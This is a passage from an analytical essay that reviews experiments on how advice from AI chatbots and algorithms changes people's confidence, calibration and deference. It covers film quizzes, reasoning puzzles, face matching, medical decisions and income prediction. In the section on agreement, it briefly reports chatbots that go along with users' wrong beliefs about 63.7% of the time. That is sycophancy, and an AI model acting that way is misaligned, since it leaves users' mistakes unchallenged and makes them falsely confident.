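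Looking only at the faulty trials in an experiment selects for mistakes in the same way. On those trials, the woman's calibration gap would be +71 with the weaker AI and +97 with the better one. So the overconfidence of about 45 points on faulty trials in Shaw and Nave's third experiment doesn't by itself show that anyone reasoned badly. On accurate trials, a calibrated follower would be underconfident, because she would be 82% sure and always right. Shaw and Nave's participants were overconfident by about 8 points even on those trials, which sensible reliance on a good adviser can't explain. But they answered many of those puzzles without opening the chat, and people working alone are very overconfident on these puzzles, so the excess may have little to do with the AI.

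The table also bears on claim (b), that people are as sure when the advice is wrong as when it is right. With the weaker AI, the woman would be 11 points less sure when the advice is wrong, because she would disagree with it more often. Shaw and Nave found no such drop, which looks like a failure of self-monitoring.

But the chatbot's wrong answer in their puzzles was also the answer that tempts most people. In the third experiment, people without AI got 52.7% of the puzzles right. If nearly everyone else gave the tempting answer, people's first thoughts would have matched the chatbot's answer on about 53% of accurate trials and 47% of faulty ones, so agreement would have been almost no help in spotting wrong advice. A sensible person who relied only on agreement would have been about two points less sure on faulty trials (own calculation), a difference that could easily have gone undetected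 in the experiment. Participants had more than agreement to go on, though, since anyone can check the bat-and-ball answer by adding up the two prices.

### Whether the added confidence was irrational

Following good advice is sensible, so it is hard to show that people rely on AI too much. To avoid this problem, Marcoccia and colleagues designed a film quiz in which the AI was nearly always wrong. They argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool therefore can't explain why participants stopped saying "I don't know", and conclude that people tend to defer to AI output. Their argument is about declining to answer, but it applies to confidence too.

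The paper supports this with three further observations. People usually give advice too little weight, moving only about a third of the way from their own view towards the adviser's. Participants with AI got fewer answers right than those without it, so some must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. Advice that contradicts a person's hunch normally lowers confidence, but confidence rose in the film quiz.

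The objection is that delegating to the AI could have been reasonable given what people knew, even if its bad advice meant that delegating wouldn't help them. The published procedure includes no warning to participants that the AI failed on such questions. They also never saw the model's name, so they probably judged it by chatbots they had used before.

Fairly high confidence in those chatbots might have been justified. The three leading chatbots that Marcoccia and colleagues tried on the film questions together gave 13 correct answers out of 18 by the researchers' key, or 72% (own count). Participants with AI and no money at stake reported an average confidence of 76. That was close to reasonable if they expected the unnamed AI to do about as well as a leading chatbot. But 18 replies are a small sample, and nobody asked the participants what they expected.

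The rise in confidence after contradictory advice could also have been reasonable. The film questions had many possible answers, so two independent wrong answers would seldom match. Suppose a man is 30% sure that the football shirts were red (about the average confidence without AI) and believes the AI is right 80% of the time. If the AI answers "green", he should be 8% sure of red and about 74% sure of green (own calculation). If he submits green, he should be more than twice as confident in it as he was in his first answer, even though the AI contradicted him.

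A weak starting point may also explain why participants in the film quiz didn't discount the advice as people usually do. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people judged from photographs whether someone was older than 21, without knowing how reliable the AI was. The advice raised their accuracy from 61.8% to 66.2%. The AI was 76.3% accurate, so they gained less than a third of what they would have gained by always following it. Similarly, in one condition of *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026), people gave an AI prediction about half the weight of a private impression. Anyone can form an impression of a face, but most participants in the film quiz probably had no answer of their own that they wanted to defend.

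Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, turn the objection into a general standard. In their example, a person who takes an umbrella after seeing a weather forecast hasn't made a bad decision just because it didn't rain. They argue that an experiment can attribute poor decisions to bias only if it gave participants the information a rational person would need to find the best response. Of 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that claimed to find flaws in people's decisions, only 10 met this standard in at least one condition. The film quiz doesn't meet it, because its published procedure gives participants no way to know how often the AI was right. That limits what the researchers can conclude, but it doesn't show that the participants were sensible.

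Some evidence suggests that participants had reason to be less confident. One of the stored AI answers wrongly named Monica Bellucci, instead of Paola Cortellesi, as the actress who played Monica in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Anyone who knew the film had a reason to doubt the rest of the answer. Participants also consulted the AI less and got more answers right when they could win or lose money, which suggests that some had knowledge they hadn't bothered to use.

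Using that knowledge takes effort, and a sensible person weighs the effort against the reward. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models a user who sees the AI's advice and then decides how much more information to gather, at a cost, before acting. In the film quiz, participants with money at stake won or lost 10 cents per question. For someone who was 76% sure of the AI's answer, a check that always revealed the right answer would have been worth only about 5 cents (own calculation). A reward that small could excuse people for not checking their answers, but not for being overconfident in them.

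The participants would be easiest to criticize if they had given up answers they were nearly certain of. Someone who is 95% sure should keep their answer when an AI with 80% accuracy contradicts it, but someone who is 30% sure should usually give theirs up, even though it will sometimes have been right. The published averages don't show how sure people without AI were of the answers they got right, so they can't show whether participants more often gave up answers they were sure of or ones they doubted.

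Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to AI can be the best policy, and their first experiment comes close to such a case. The chatbot was right about half the time, while people without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles, so an average participant would have done slightly better by copying every answer than by working alone. This agrees with a mathematical model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), in which readiness to accept advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person.

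If an adviser is right half the time, a confidence of about 50 is reasonable for answers copied from it, but participants with AI averaged 77. Part of that excess didn't come from the chatbot, since people working alone were also overconfident by about 20 points. The rest could have come from participants misjudging the chatbot's accuracy, which Shaw and Nave had hidden from them.

### Separating wrong beliefs about the AI from poor self-monitoring

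People may have mistakenly believed that the AI was right about three-quarters of the time and reasoned correctly from that belief. Or they may have stopped monitoring how well founded their answers were, and felt sure simply because an answer was on the screen. Marcoccia and colleagues leave the cause open, but suggest trust in the AI, a feeling that it is easier to commit to an answer that is already there, or a fluent reply that keeps people from feeling their usual doubt.

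How often people follow the AI doesn't show how much confidence is reasonable afterward. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) offers a more refined measure that separates two kinds of loss, one from relying on AI too much or too little overall and the other from failing to tell when the AI is the better judge. But it measures people's choices, not how sure they feel.

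A better test would ask participants before the quiz how many out of 100 questions like these they expect the AI to get right. If a participant says 75 and then rates her confidence in the answers she copies at 76, her mistake is in her belief about the AI. If she says 40 and still rates her confidence at 76, her self-monitoring has failed. The question has to be about the specific kind of task, because a general trust questionnaire, like the one Shaw and Nave used, can't separate trust in a chatbot's arithmetic from trust in its knowledge of films.

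*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which 200 participants rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI separately before deciding whether to ask for advice. Those who were more confident in the AI asked for advice more often. Asking participants about reliability might itself make them more sceptical, so an experimenter should ask only half of them and check whether the other half behave differently.

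Some mistaken beliefs probably come from experience with other tasks. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people carried their beliefs about an AI's accuracy from one task to the next, and it holds that a rational person would start afresh each time. That standard seems too strict, because an AI that does well on one task may well do better than average on others. But carrying beliefs over would mislead people in a quiz of questions the AI is unusually bad at.

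Feedback can also test whether misplaced confidence comes from a mistaken belief about the AI's accuracy. When people with that belief learn that the AI has been wrong, they should lower both their estimate of its reliability and their confidence in the answers they copy. If only their estimate falls, the problem is self-monitoring. Shaw and Nave added feedback to their third experiment partly because it should weaken deference that depends on how accurate people think the AI is. Feedback and bonuses together led people to override wrong advice more often, but they still followed more than half of it.

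That remaining deference may be rational, because people can learn only so much from a few puzzles. Suppose a man has seen a chatbot get eight out of ten earlier questions right, and then sees it get three out of six puzzles right. If he gives every answer equal weight, he should now estimate its accuracy at 11 out of 16, or 69%. If he had earlier seen it get 40 out of 50 right, he should still estimate 77%. Hullman and colleagues likewise note that people learn little from any single trial, so experiments that rely on feedback need many trials.

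Telling participants the AI's accuracy would be quicker. If people in the film quiz knew that the AI got only about one in ten of these questions right, and were still 76% sure of the answers they copied from it, a mistaken belief about its reliability could no longer justify their confidence.

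## What happens when the AI agrees or disagrees with a first judgement

People should become more confident when an AI agrees with their first judgement and less confident when it disagrees. The same wrong advice can therefore raise one person's confidence and lower another's, depending on what each of them first thought.

In a judgement-first design, where people answer alone before they see the advice, wrong advice can meet a first answer in four ways:

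- The person was wrong, and the AI gives the same wrong answer.
- The person was right, the AI contradicts her, and she keeps her answer.
- The person was right, the AI contradicts her, and she switches to its answer.
- The person was wrong, and the AI gives a different wrong answer.

A sensible person should become surer when the AI gives the same wrong answer as she did, and less sure when it disagrees with a right answer that she keeps. If she switches to the AI's answer, her confidence in her old one must have fallen a long way, but she may be fairly sure of the new one. When she and the AI give different wrong answers, she has reason to doubt both.

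### Matching faces

The last of the three experiments in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) came close to separating these cases. In it, 86 people living in Germany judged whether pairs of photographs showed one man or two different men, with advice from a real face-recognition model that was right about 92.5% of the pairs. Participants knew the model could be wrong, but not how often.

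Each participant judged 40 pairs without AI, 40 with the AI's verdict beside the photographs, and 40 in a judgement-first block. In that last block, the verdict appeared only if it contradicted the participant's answer. The participant then gave a final answer and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 7.

The published percentages are detailed enough to work out how many decisions of each kind participants made in the judgement-first block.

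| AI's verdict | First answer | What the participant did | Final answer | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Saw no advice | Right | 2,844 |
| Right | Wrong | Switched | Right | 200 |
| Right | Wrong | Kept the answer | Wrong | 138 |
| Wrong | Right | Kept the answer | Right | 161 |
| Wrong | Right | Switched | Wrong | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Saw no advice | Wrong | 66 |

The table has no row for two different wrong answers because a pair either matches or doesn't, so an AI that contradicts a wrong answer must be right.

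When wrong advice contradicted a right answer, participants kept their answer 84% of the time (161 of 192), and they felt surest about these decisions. They were less sure both when they gave in to wrong advice and when they kept a wrong answer against right advice. In the film quiz, by contrast, people were highly confident in answers that were nearly all wrong.

The ratings don't show that the disagreement lowered anyone's confidence, because Kokje and colleagues didn't ask for a rating before the advice appeared. People who kept a right answer may have been the most confident from the start. The finding about giving in also rests on only 31 decisions, and Kokje and colleagues warn that they had few trials with wrong advice.

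Participants who switched to a right answer were no more confident than those who made mistakes. Their doubt was misplaced, because 87% of the answers they switched to were right (200 of 231), compared with 54% of the answers they kept (161 of 299). Kokje and colleagues conclude that people view advice sceptically once they have formed their own judgement.

Some of that scepticism was useful. The AI was right in 338 of the 530 disagreements, so participants would have been right 64% of the time if they had always switched. Their actual choices were right 68% of the time (361 of 530), which means they had some ability to tell when to keep their own answer. But they also kept 138 wrong answers after the AI gave them the right one.

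University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes a habit that may explain this. People accept that an adviser knows more than they do on average, but slightly too often they decide that the case in front of them is an exception. They did this even when they had been told how good they and the adviser were, and it did the most harm with the best advisers.

### Wrong answers that nobody challenged

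Participants gave 97 wrong answers that matched a wrong verdict from the AI. In 31 of these decisions, they had changed their answer to match the AI's. In the other 66, at the bottom of the table, they had already made the same mistake on their own. These 66 get less attention, but they make up about two-thirds of the total. The calculation for Shaw and Nave's puzzles gave a similar proportion, although the two tasks have little in common.

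Participants saw no advice on those 66 pairs, but they could work out that the AI agreed with them, because Kokje and colleagues had explained that its verdict would appear only if it contradicted theirs. The experiment collected confidence ratings only after disagreements, so it leaves out agreement, the one case in which wrong advice should make a sensible person more confident.

When people saw the AI's verdict beside the photographs from the start, their answers matched a wrong verdict on 2.1% of all pairs. In the judgement-first block, the figure was 2.8%, even though people gave in to visible wrong advice less than half as often. Kokje and colleagues attribute the difference to first answers that happened to match the AI's error and so did not prompt people to look again.

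### A scripted disagreement about money

A better test of whether disagreement lowers confidence would measure confidence before and after the advice. Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School ran such an experiment with 440 people. Salvador (2026) describes it in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, a news report on their paper in *Decision Support Systems*. After a short conversation with another player, each participant decided how much money to give that player. They then predicted how much the other player had given them and rated their confidence. Next they saw an estimate labelled as coming from an AI and made a final prediction.

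The researchers set the estimate above or below each participant's prediction, so the two always differed. No AI had analysed the conversation. Participants' confidence fell afterwards, and it fell more among those who rejected the estimate than among those who accepted it.

That difference is roughly what one would expect of sensible people who take the AI seriously. The AI's disagreement gives them a reason to doubt their first prediction. If they move to the AI's estimate, their new prediction has its support, which makes up for some of the doubt. If they keep their first prediction, it doesn't. The people who rejected the advice provide the clearest evidence for a fall in confidence because they rated the same prediction twice, while those who moved rated a different one the second time.

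Two other things could explain the fall in confidence. The experiment had no group that answered twice without seeing advice, so some of the fall could come from thinking about the question again. The people who rejected the advice had also probably started out more confident. Among participants whose confidence matched their accuracy, only 14% of the highly confident moved towards the estimate, compared with 48% of those with low confidence. Unusually high ratings tend to be lower the second time, whatever happens in between, so the people who rejected the advice might have shown the larger fall anyway.

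This result is compatible with the face-matching experiment, where people who rejected wrong advice were the most confident, because that experiment measured the level of confidence and this one measured the change in it. Someone whose confidence drops from 95 to 80 after a disagreement has lost more confidence than someone who drops from 60 to 55, but is still much more confident.

A person who keeps her prediction is as accurate as before, so losing confidence improves her calibration if she was overconfident and worsens it if she wasn't. The AI's estimate gave her no real information about whether she was right, because it had been set relative to her own prediction and not to the true amount, but she had no way of knowing this.

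This is also a task in which the participant and the estimate can both be wrong in different ways. If a participant predicts that she received $4, the estimate says $6, and the true amount is $2, both answers are wrong, and moving towards the estimate takes her further from the truth. It is therefore a mistake to assume, when the two disagree, that one of them must be right. Suppose a doctor has to choose among four diagnoses. She is right 70% of the time and the AI 80% of the time, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong diagnoses. When they disagree, the AI is right 57% of the time, the doctor 33%, and neither of them 10% (own calculation). If she switches to the AI's diagnosis and forgets that both might be wrong, she will be 63% sure when she should be 57% sure.

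### Doctors and wrong recommendations

In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies of health professionals who used AI advice. Incorrect advice usually made their decisions worse. It also lowered their confidence in two experiments, one on chest X-rays and one on electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), but not in a third, on antidepressants.

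The electrocardiogram experiment, *Automation bias in medicine* (Bond, Novotny and colleagues, 2018), analysed 9,000 readings by doctors in specialist training. The doctors saw no automated diagnosis for a third of the readings, a single diagnosis for another third, and several for the rest. The single diagnosis was wrong half the time. A wrong diagnosis cut accuracy by 43% among trainee cardiologists and by 59% among trainees in other fields. It also lowered confidence, and seemed to do so more among the non-cardiologists, but that difference could be due to chance (p = .065).

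These doctors were less sure when the machine was wrong, but they still made far more mistakes. Many may have noticed that the trace didn't fit the machine's diagnosis and deferred to it anyway.

Wrong advice can make people overconfident even when it lowers their confidence, because it can lower their accuracy even more. If wrong advice cuts a doctor's accuracy from 70% to 40% and her confidence from 70 to 60, her calibration gap (confidence minus accuracy) grows from 0 to +20.

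The exception is *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021), an experiment in which 220 American clinicians, nearly nine in ten of them psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician saw five cases without a recommendation and twelve with one. The researchers wrote the recommendations and made one in three a poor choice for that patient. Five specialists had scored each drug for each patient as 0, 0.5 or 1. Clinicians rated their confidence in every choice from 1 to 5.

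| | Average score for the choice | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 0.357 | 3.67 |
| Good recommendation | 0.384 | 3.65 |
| Poor recommendation | 0.299 | 3.62 |

Poor recommendations clearly worsened the choices, lowering the average score by about a sixth. Confidence hardly changed, and the small differences could be due to chance (p = .133). With this many ratings the averages are fairly precise, so a fall in confidence of more than about 0.15 points on the five-point scale is unlikely. Choices were worst when a poor recommendation came with a list of the features of the patient's history it was based on. The average score then dropped to 0.262, while confidence was 3.67, the same as with no recommendation.

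One possible reason confidence didn't fall is that the recommendation appeared together with the patient's details, so clinicians had no first answer of their own for it to contradict. They also saw a list of five drugs, and in the faulty cases only the top one was a poor choice. A psychiatrist who had a different drug in mind could well have found it further down the list and taken that as support.

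Many clinicians may also have given the recommendations little weight. Those who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, and those who said they were extremely familiar chose it 5% of the time. Advice that people mostly ignore can't change their confidence much. The experiment wasn't designed to separate these explanations, so it is weak evidence that order matters.

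### Why agreement raises confidence

Most of the evidence concerns disagreement, partly because two of the experiments recorded confidence only when the AI disagreed. This gives a one-sided picture, as the face-matching figures show. Participants' first answers in the judgement-first block were right 88% of the time. The answers the AI agreed with were right 98% of the time, compared with 36% for those it contradicted. Someone who knew these figures should have started out 88% sure, then become 10 points more confident when the AI agreed and 52 points less confident when it disagreed.

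But the AI agreed on 85% of pairs and disagreed on 15%. The many small rises and the few large falls cancel out, so her average confidence in her first answers would stay at 88. This is a general rule of probability. People who reason correctly and have accurate expectations about the adviser can't expect advice to make them more or less sure of their first answer on average. The chance to change their answer when the advice is better makes them surer overall.

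In an experiment that covers only disagreements, advice will therefore lower people's confidence in their first answers, even if they reason perfectly and the AI is excellent. In Soleimanof and Neufeld's experiment, the AI always disagreed with the participants. A good AI will mostly agree with someone who uses it every day, so that person should feel a little surer most of the time.

The rise will be too large if people overlook mistakes they share with the adviser, and the face-matching experiment had many of these. Participants' first answers were wrong on 11% of the pairs that the AI got right, but on 26% of the pairs that it got wrong. Some pairs of men look alike, and both people and software misjudge them. The AI agreed with 66 wrong answers, compared with about 30 if the errors had been independent (own calculations).

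This did little harm here, because the AI was so accurate that the answers it agreed with were still nearly always right. It matters much more when the AI is less accurate, or when a question has a tempting wrong answer, as in Shaw and Nave's puzzles. A person who thought the ball cost 10 cents and then read the same answer from the chatbot had learned almost nothing, yet it would have felt like a second opinion. This is called a spurious consensus, in which two parties agree because the same thing misled them both.

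People may also become surer for a reason that has little to do with evidence. According to an idea psychologists call self-consistency, people judge how sure to be by how consistently the considerations that come to mind favour one answer. If someone thinks of three reasons to choose red and none to choose green, they feel sure of red. If an AI also recommends red, they have a fourth reason and feel surer, whether or not the AI had independent grounds for its answer.

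An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by telling some participants that the AI had seen their answer and copied it. Anyone who treats the AI's agreement as evidence should then ignore it. If participants still became surer of their answers, the cause would have to be something like self-consistency. The experiment would also show whether people discount an AI that they know tends to agree with them.

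Batista and Griffiths's number-rule puzzle provides the most direct evidence on what happens when an AI supports a wrong answer. Confidence rose among people shown examples chosen to fit their guess, and fell by about twice as much among those shown examples chosen to contradict it. This fits the face-matching arithmetic, in which support should raise confidence by less than contradiction lowers it. However, the experiment is only an approximate test of claim (c), that a person's confidence in an answer is higher after the advice than before it, because participants could change their guesses between ratings and the chatbot supplied examples instead of an answer.

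A chatbot that tends to agree with its users would support many wrong answers that an independent AI would contradict. Participants in the face-matching experiment gave 404 wrong first answers, and the AI contradicted 338 of them. It could do so because it judged the photographs without knowing what the participants thought. Suppose participants had instead told their answers to a chatbot that went along with wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time, the average rate for stated opinions that Batista and Griffiths cite. It would have contradicted only about 147 of the wrong answers and supported the other 257 (own calculation, assuming that the rate carries over to photographs). About four times as many mistakes would have gone unchallenged, and the people who made them would have had more reason to feel sure.

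### When there is no first answer to contradict

People with access to AI were so sure of themselves in the film quiz and the puzzles probably because they seldom disagreed with the AI. Even if wrong advice tends to contradict people who are right, and contradiction lowers confidence, this can only happen when the person already has a view that differs from the AI's.

In the film quiz, most people probably had no initial view for the AI to contradict on questions such as what car Monica drives. They could also consult the AI before committing to an answer. In the puzzles, people usually had a first thought, but it was often the same wrong answer that the chatbot gave, so the advice supported their mistake when it should have made them doubt it.

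People who can choose when to consult an AI also tend to do so when their views are weakest. In their first experiment, Kokje and colleagues let 80 people choose whether to see the AI's verdict on each pair of faces. The participants asked for it on 27% of the pairs, and they agreed with it more often than when it appeared unrequested. Kokje and colleagues take this to mean that people asked when they were undecided. An undecided person has little reason to reject the advice. The film quiz was similar in that people could choose when to consult the AI, and most people may use chatbots this way.

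Having an impression of one's own may matter more than stating it first. In Kokje and colleagues' second experiment, all 77 participants saw the AI's verdict straight away and could then ask how similar it had rated the two faces. They asked on 20% of the pairs where the verdict was wrong and 12% of those where it was right, and they followed the AI less often when they had asked. So some of them noticed that a wrong verdict didn't fit what they saw, although they had never given their own answer. They could check the verdict by looking at the faces, whereas the film quiz gave people nothing to look at.

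This account doesn't explain why poor recommendations didn't lower psychiatrists' confidence, since the psychiatrists must have had views about which antidepressant to prescribe. The experiments also differ in so many ways, from the subject matter to the rating scale, that comparing them can't establish why their results differ. A proper test would give people the same questions, randomly decide whether they answer before or after seeing the advice, and ask for their confidence every time. Kokje and colleagues had two suitable blocks but couldn't compare confidence between them because they asked for ratings only after a disagreement.

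The result of such a test would probably depend on the questions. With the faces, people's first answers matched the AI's verdict on 89% of pairs where it was right and 26% where it was wrong. A sensible person who always followed the AI, and judged how sure to be only by whether it had agreed with her, would be about 22 points less sure when it was wrong than when it was right (own calculation). With the puzzles, the same calculation gives a difference of only about two points. Answering first would therefore do much more to warn people about wrong advice on faces than on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, where they would mostly have made the same mistake as the AI.

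## Fluent answers, borrowed certainty and the threshold for answering

An AI's answer can make people surer even if they had no view of their own beforehand. The answer may include a percentage or the words "I am sure", appear within a second, or give a paragraph of reasons. People might adopt the confidence an AI displays, or read confidence into an answer that displays none. Having an answer available might also change how much people feel they need to know before they reply, which is how Marcoccia and colleagues tentatively interpret their film quiz. This interpretation is about when people answer rather than how sure they feel, and it doesn't fit the quiz's confidence ratings well.

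### Taking on the AI's confidence

When two people make decisions together, their confidence tends to converge, even if one of them is better at the task. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, tested whether people's confidence also moves towards an AI's. They asked 270 people in the United States to predict whether individuals in a census dataset earned more than $50,000 a year, using eight facts such as age, occupation and weekly working hours. Participants answered on a slider that also recorded their confidence, from 51% to 100%.

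Each participant made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI, and then 40 more alone. The AI showed its confidence as a percentage with every prediction. The researchers had picked questions on which it was right 80% of the time and its confidence averaged 80.4%, so it was well calibrated overall. Participants were right 64% of the time on their own.

Li and colleagues randomly assigned people to work with the AI in one of three ways. Some received its advice and made the final decision themselves. For others, either the person or the AI made the final decision, depending on which was more confident. The rest watched the AI decide. Half of the participants also found out after every question whether they had been right.

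Every participant gave their prediction and confidence before seeing the AI's, so their first confidence rating on a question can't have been a reaction to the AI's answer to that question or to whether the two agreed. The AI could only have influenced that rating through what the participant had seen on earlier questions.

Li and colleagues measured the distance between each participant's average confidence and the AI's. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much that distance shrank compared with the first 40 questions.

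| | While working with the AI | Afterwards, alone again |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| No feedback | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Feedback after every question | 0.32 | 0.18 (could be chance) |

About 70% of the overall shift remained after the AI was removed. Feedback weakened the effect, probably because it showed participants how often they were right. The shift didn't clearly depend on how people worked with the AI, and even watching seems to have been enough to produce it. But the shift was small. Its size of 0.42 standard deviations is probably only two or three points on the confidence scale, judging by how much people's ratings varied when the AI advised them (own estimate).

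The experiment had no group that answered all 120 questions without an AI, which leaves other explanations open. Confidence might change with practice, and people whose average confidence was unusually high or low on the first 40 questions would tend to be less extreme on the next 40 even without the AI. Some very confident participants became less confident while less confident ones became more so, which, as Li and colleagues point out, means the AI can't simply have made everyone surer. A general drift towards the middle would produce the same pattern. The last 40 questions provide better evidence of the AI's influence, because participants' confidence moved slightly away from the AI's level once the AI was removed. Neither the effect of practice nor a drift towards the middle would be likely to reverse at that point.

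Whether the shift improved people's calibration depended on where they started. Suppose a man is right 64% of the time and is 72% sure on average. If he moves halfway to the AI's 80%, he will be 76% sure, and his overconfidence will grow from 8 to 12 points. A woman with the same accuracy who is 90% sure would improve by moving halfway, because her overconfidence would shrink from 26 to 21 points. While working with the AI, 201 of the 270 participants were, like the man, overconfident but less confident than the AI. Only 25 were, like the woman, overconfident and more confident than the AI. The other 44 were underconfident, so moving towards the AI would have helped them until their confidence exceeded their accuracy.

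The 90 people who received advice also rated their confidence in their final decisions. Their average confidence ratings differed from the AI's confidence by 7.9 points before the advice and 3.0 points after it. Li and colleagues suggest that people adopted some of the AI's confidence along with its predictions.

Good reasoning would have produced the same result. Participants' final answers matched the AI's on 88% of questions, and the AI was right 80% of the time. Someone who always followed it should be about 80% sure on average, whether or not they look at its percentages. If the AI is well calibrated, it is sensible to adopt its certainty along with its answer. The error is to keep that certainty when working alone, and be 80% sure of answers that are right 64% of the time.

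Even the carry-over may have been partly reasonable. Participants probably didn't know how predictable people's incomes are, and the AI's usual confidence of about 80% suggests that they are fairly predictable. A participant who became more confident for that reason would have learned something real about the task but overlooked that the AI was better at it than she was.

To show that people borrow the confidence an AI displays, an experimenter would have to vary that confidence at random and keep the AI's predictions the same. One group might see confidence percentages averaging 65 and another see percentages averaging 95. If the second group were then surer of their own unaided answers, the percentages must have caused the difference, because both groups received equally good advice. Li and colleagues used only one level of AI confidence.

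Their design comes close to testing claim (c), that people are more confident in an answer after advice than before it, because those who received advice rated their confidence both times. But the published results measure how close the ratings were to the AI's level and combine right and wrong advice. They don't show how confident people were after following one of the AI's eight wrong predictions.

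### Reading confidence into an answer

Chatbots seldom attach a confidence percentage to their answers, so people have to guess it. In the film quiz, the 18 stored answers were one or two sentences long and presented as fact. In one wrong answer, the Egyptian woman in *Joseph: King of Dreams* had a monkey, specified as a female capuchin.

People base such guesses partly on what they believe about machines. Colombatto and Fleming ran seven experiments, with 506 people in all, on how people judge someone else's confidence (*Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, 2026). In most of the experiments, participants watched what they were told was another person or a machine decide which of two grainy images contained a faint striped pattern, then rated the decider's confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers had generated both sets of choices and response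 times by the same rules, so only the description differed.

| What participants watched | Confidence attributed to the machine | Confidence attributed to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a pattern, at human speed ("robot") | 54 | 46 |
| Finding a pattern, at machine speed ("robot") | 64 | 52 |
| Finding a pattern, at machine speed ("computer algorithm") | 57 | 48 |
| Choosing the country with the larger or smaller population ("computer algorithm") | 63 | 59 |
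| Naming the emotion on a face ("computer algorithm") | 70 | 70 |

Participants thought the machine was more confident when it found patterns or compared populations, but not when it read faces. Colombatto and Fleming suspected that people attribute more confidence to machines where they expect machines to be accurate.

To test whether beliefs about an AI's accuracy affect how confident it seems, researchers showed people two algorithms, with feedback on every choice. One was right 79% of the time and the other 54%. In a second phase, both were right 65% of the time and the feedback stopped. Participants still rated the algorithm that had been more accurate in the first phase as more confident, at 59 against 55. Because the researchers controlled how accurate each algorithm was, this is good evidence that such beliefs do have an effect.

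It may not be the whole explanation. A 25-point difference in accuracy changed perceived confidence by less than 4 points, whereas calling the decider a machine changed it by 4 to 12 points on the pattern and population tasks. People may have strong beliefs about machines that 44 observed choices can't outweigh, or they may expect machines to be sure of themselves regardless of accuracy. In the first experiment, the difference in perceived confidence between robot and person was largest at the start and shrank as participants saw more choices, including mistakes, but didn't disappear.

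Participants also took slower answers as a sign of doubt, lowering their ratings by about 10 points for each extra second in the first pattern experiment and about 6 points in the population quiz (assuming the published coefficients are per second). This is a sensible way to judge people, who usually answer faster when they are sure, but it works poorly for chatbots, whose speed also depends on answer length and server load.

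Participants also considered how easy a question looked, attributing more confidence to the decider on easier questions when it was right, but not when it was wrong. An observer can make that adjustment only after noticing that the answer is wrong. People in the film quiz seldom could, so they had to rely on cues such as the wording and the amount of detail.

Participants in these experiments rated how sure the decider seemed, not how sure they were themselves. A quiz show viewer may think a contestant is completely confident and also know that he's wrong. Colombatto and Fleming suggest that people who overestimate an AI's confidence may adjust their own confidence to match, but they didn't test this.

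One of their experiments did look at what people do with advice. Participants found a pattern themselves, then saw advice labelled as coming from another person or an algorithm, and could change their answer. When the advice contradicted them, the odds that they would change their answer were about four times as high if it was labelled as coming from an algorithm rather than a person (own calculation). But they may have switched because they thought the algorithm was more accurate, without considering how confident it was.

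In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) came closer to measuring participants' own certainty. They showed 301 people questions with a language model's answers and asked for the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 answered the exam-style multiple-choice questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered the trivia questions.

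With the models' ordinary explanations, people overestimated how often the multiple-choice answers were right. The size of that error depends partly on the questions, because the researchers deliberately included many on which the models were uncertain, and the models got only about half of the multiple-choice questions right. People were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each at random, they would have rated the right one higher about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers would have ranked the right one higher 75% to 78% of the time. Those probabilities therefore contained information about which answers to doubt, but readers couldn't get most of it from the explanations.

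In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the answers. Each answer began with a phrase such as "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. The researchers spread these styles evenly across the questions, so the wording carried no information about whether the answer was right.

People believed the answers more when the wording was more certain. Li and colleagues lacked this kind of controlled comparison, although this one measured belief in the model's answers, not people's confidence in their later, unaided answers. People also believed longer explanations more. The long ones typically had between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones between 24 and 34. But the extra text didn't help people spot mistakes. They rated a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time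 with long explanations and 57% with none, and the data favoured the conclusion that there was no real difference.

Confidence in the model's answer can differ from confidence in one's own. In the multiple-choice version, participants also answered each question themselves, and 82% of the time they gave the model's answer. In those cases, they should have been as sure of their own answer as they were of the model's. Most participants had little else to go on. When they rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

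This is good evidence that longer explanations can make people surer of an answer without making them better at judging whether it's right, but weaker evidence that fluency is the reason. Longer explanations also contain more detail and seem to offer more evidence, and Steyvers and colleagues didn't compare smooth prose with clumsy prose of the same length and content.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checking claims were more confident with retrieved passages than with a language model's explanation, both when they were right and when they were wrong. This is some reason to doubt that smooth prose written for the task is what makes people sure, because the explanations would then be expected to have the stronger effect. With either kind of help, people's average confidence in their wrong judgements was above 60 on a scale from 0 to 100.

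To test whether people infer an AI's confidence from its speed, experimenters could delay identical answers by random amounts and tell half of the participants that the delays meant nothing. They would ask all participants how sure the AI seemed and how sure they were of their own answer. If people use speed as evidence, those who knew the delays were meaningless should ignore them. If fast answers still made them surer, speed would be affecting their confidence in some less deliberate way. The same method would work for answer length, with half of the participants told that the researchers had chosen it at random.

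### Whether a ready answer lowers the bar

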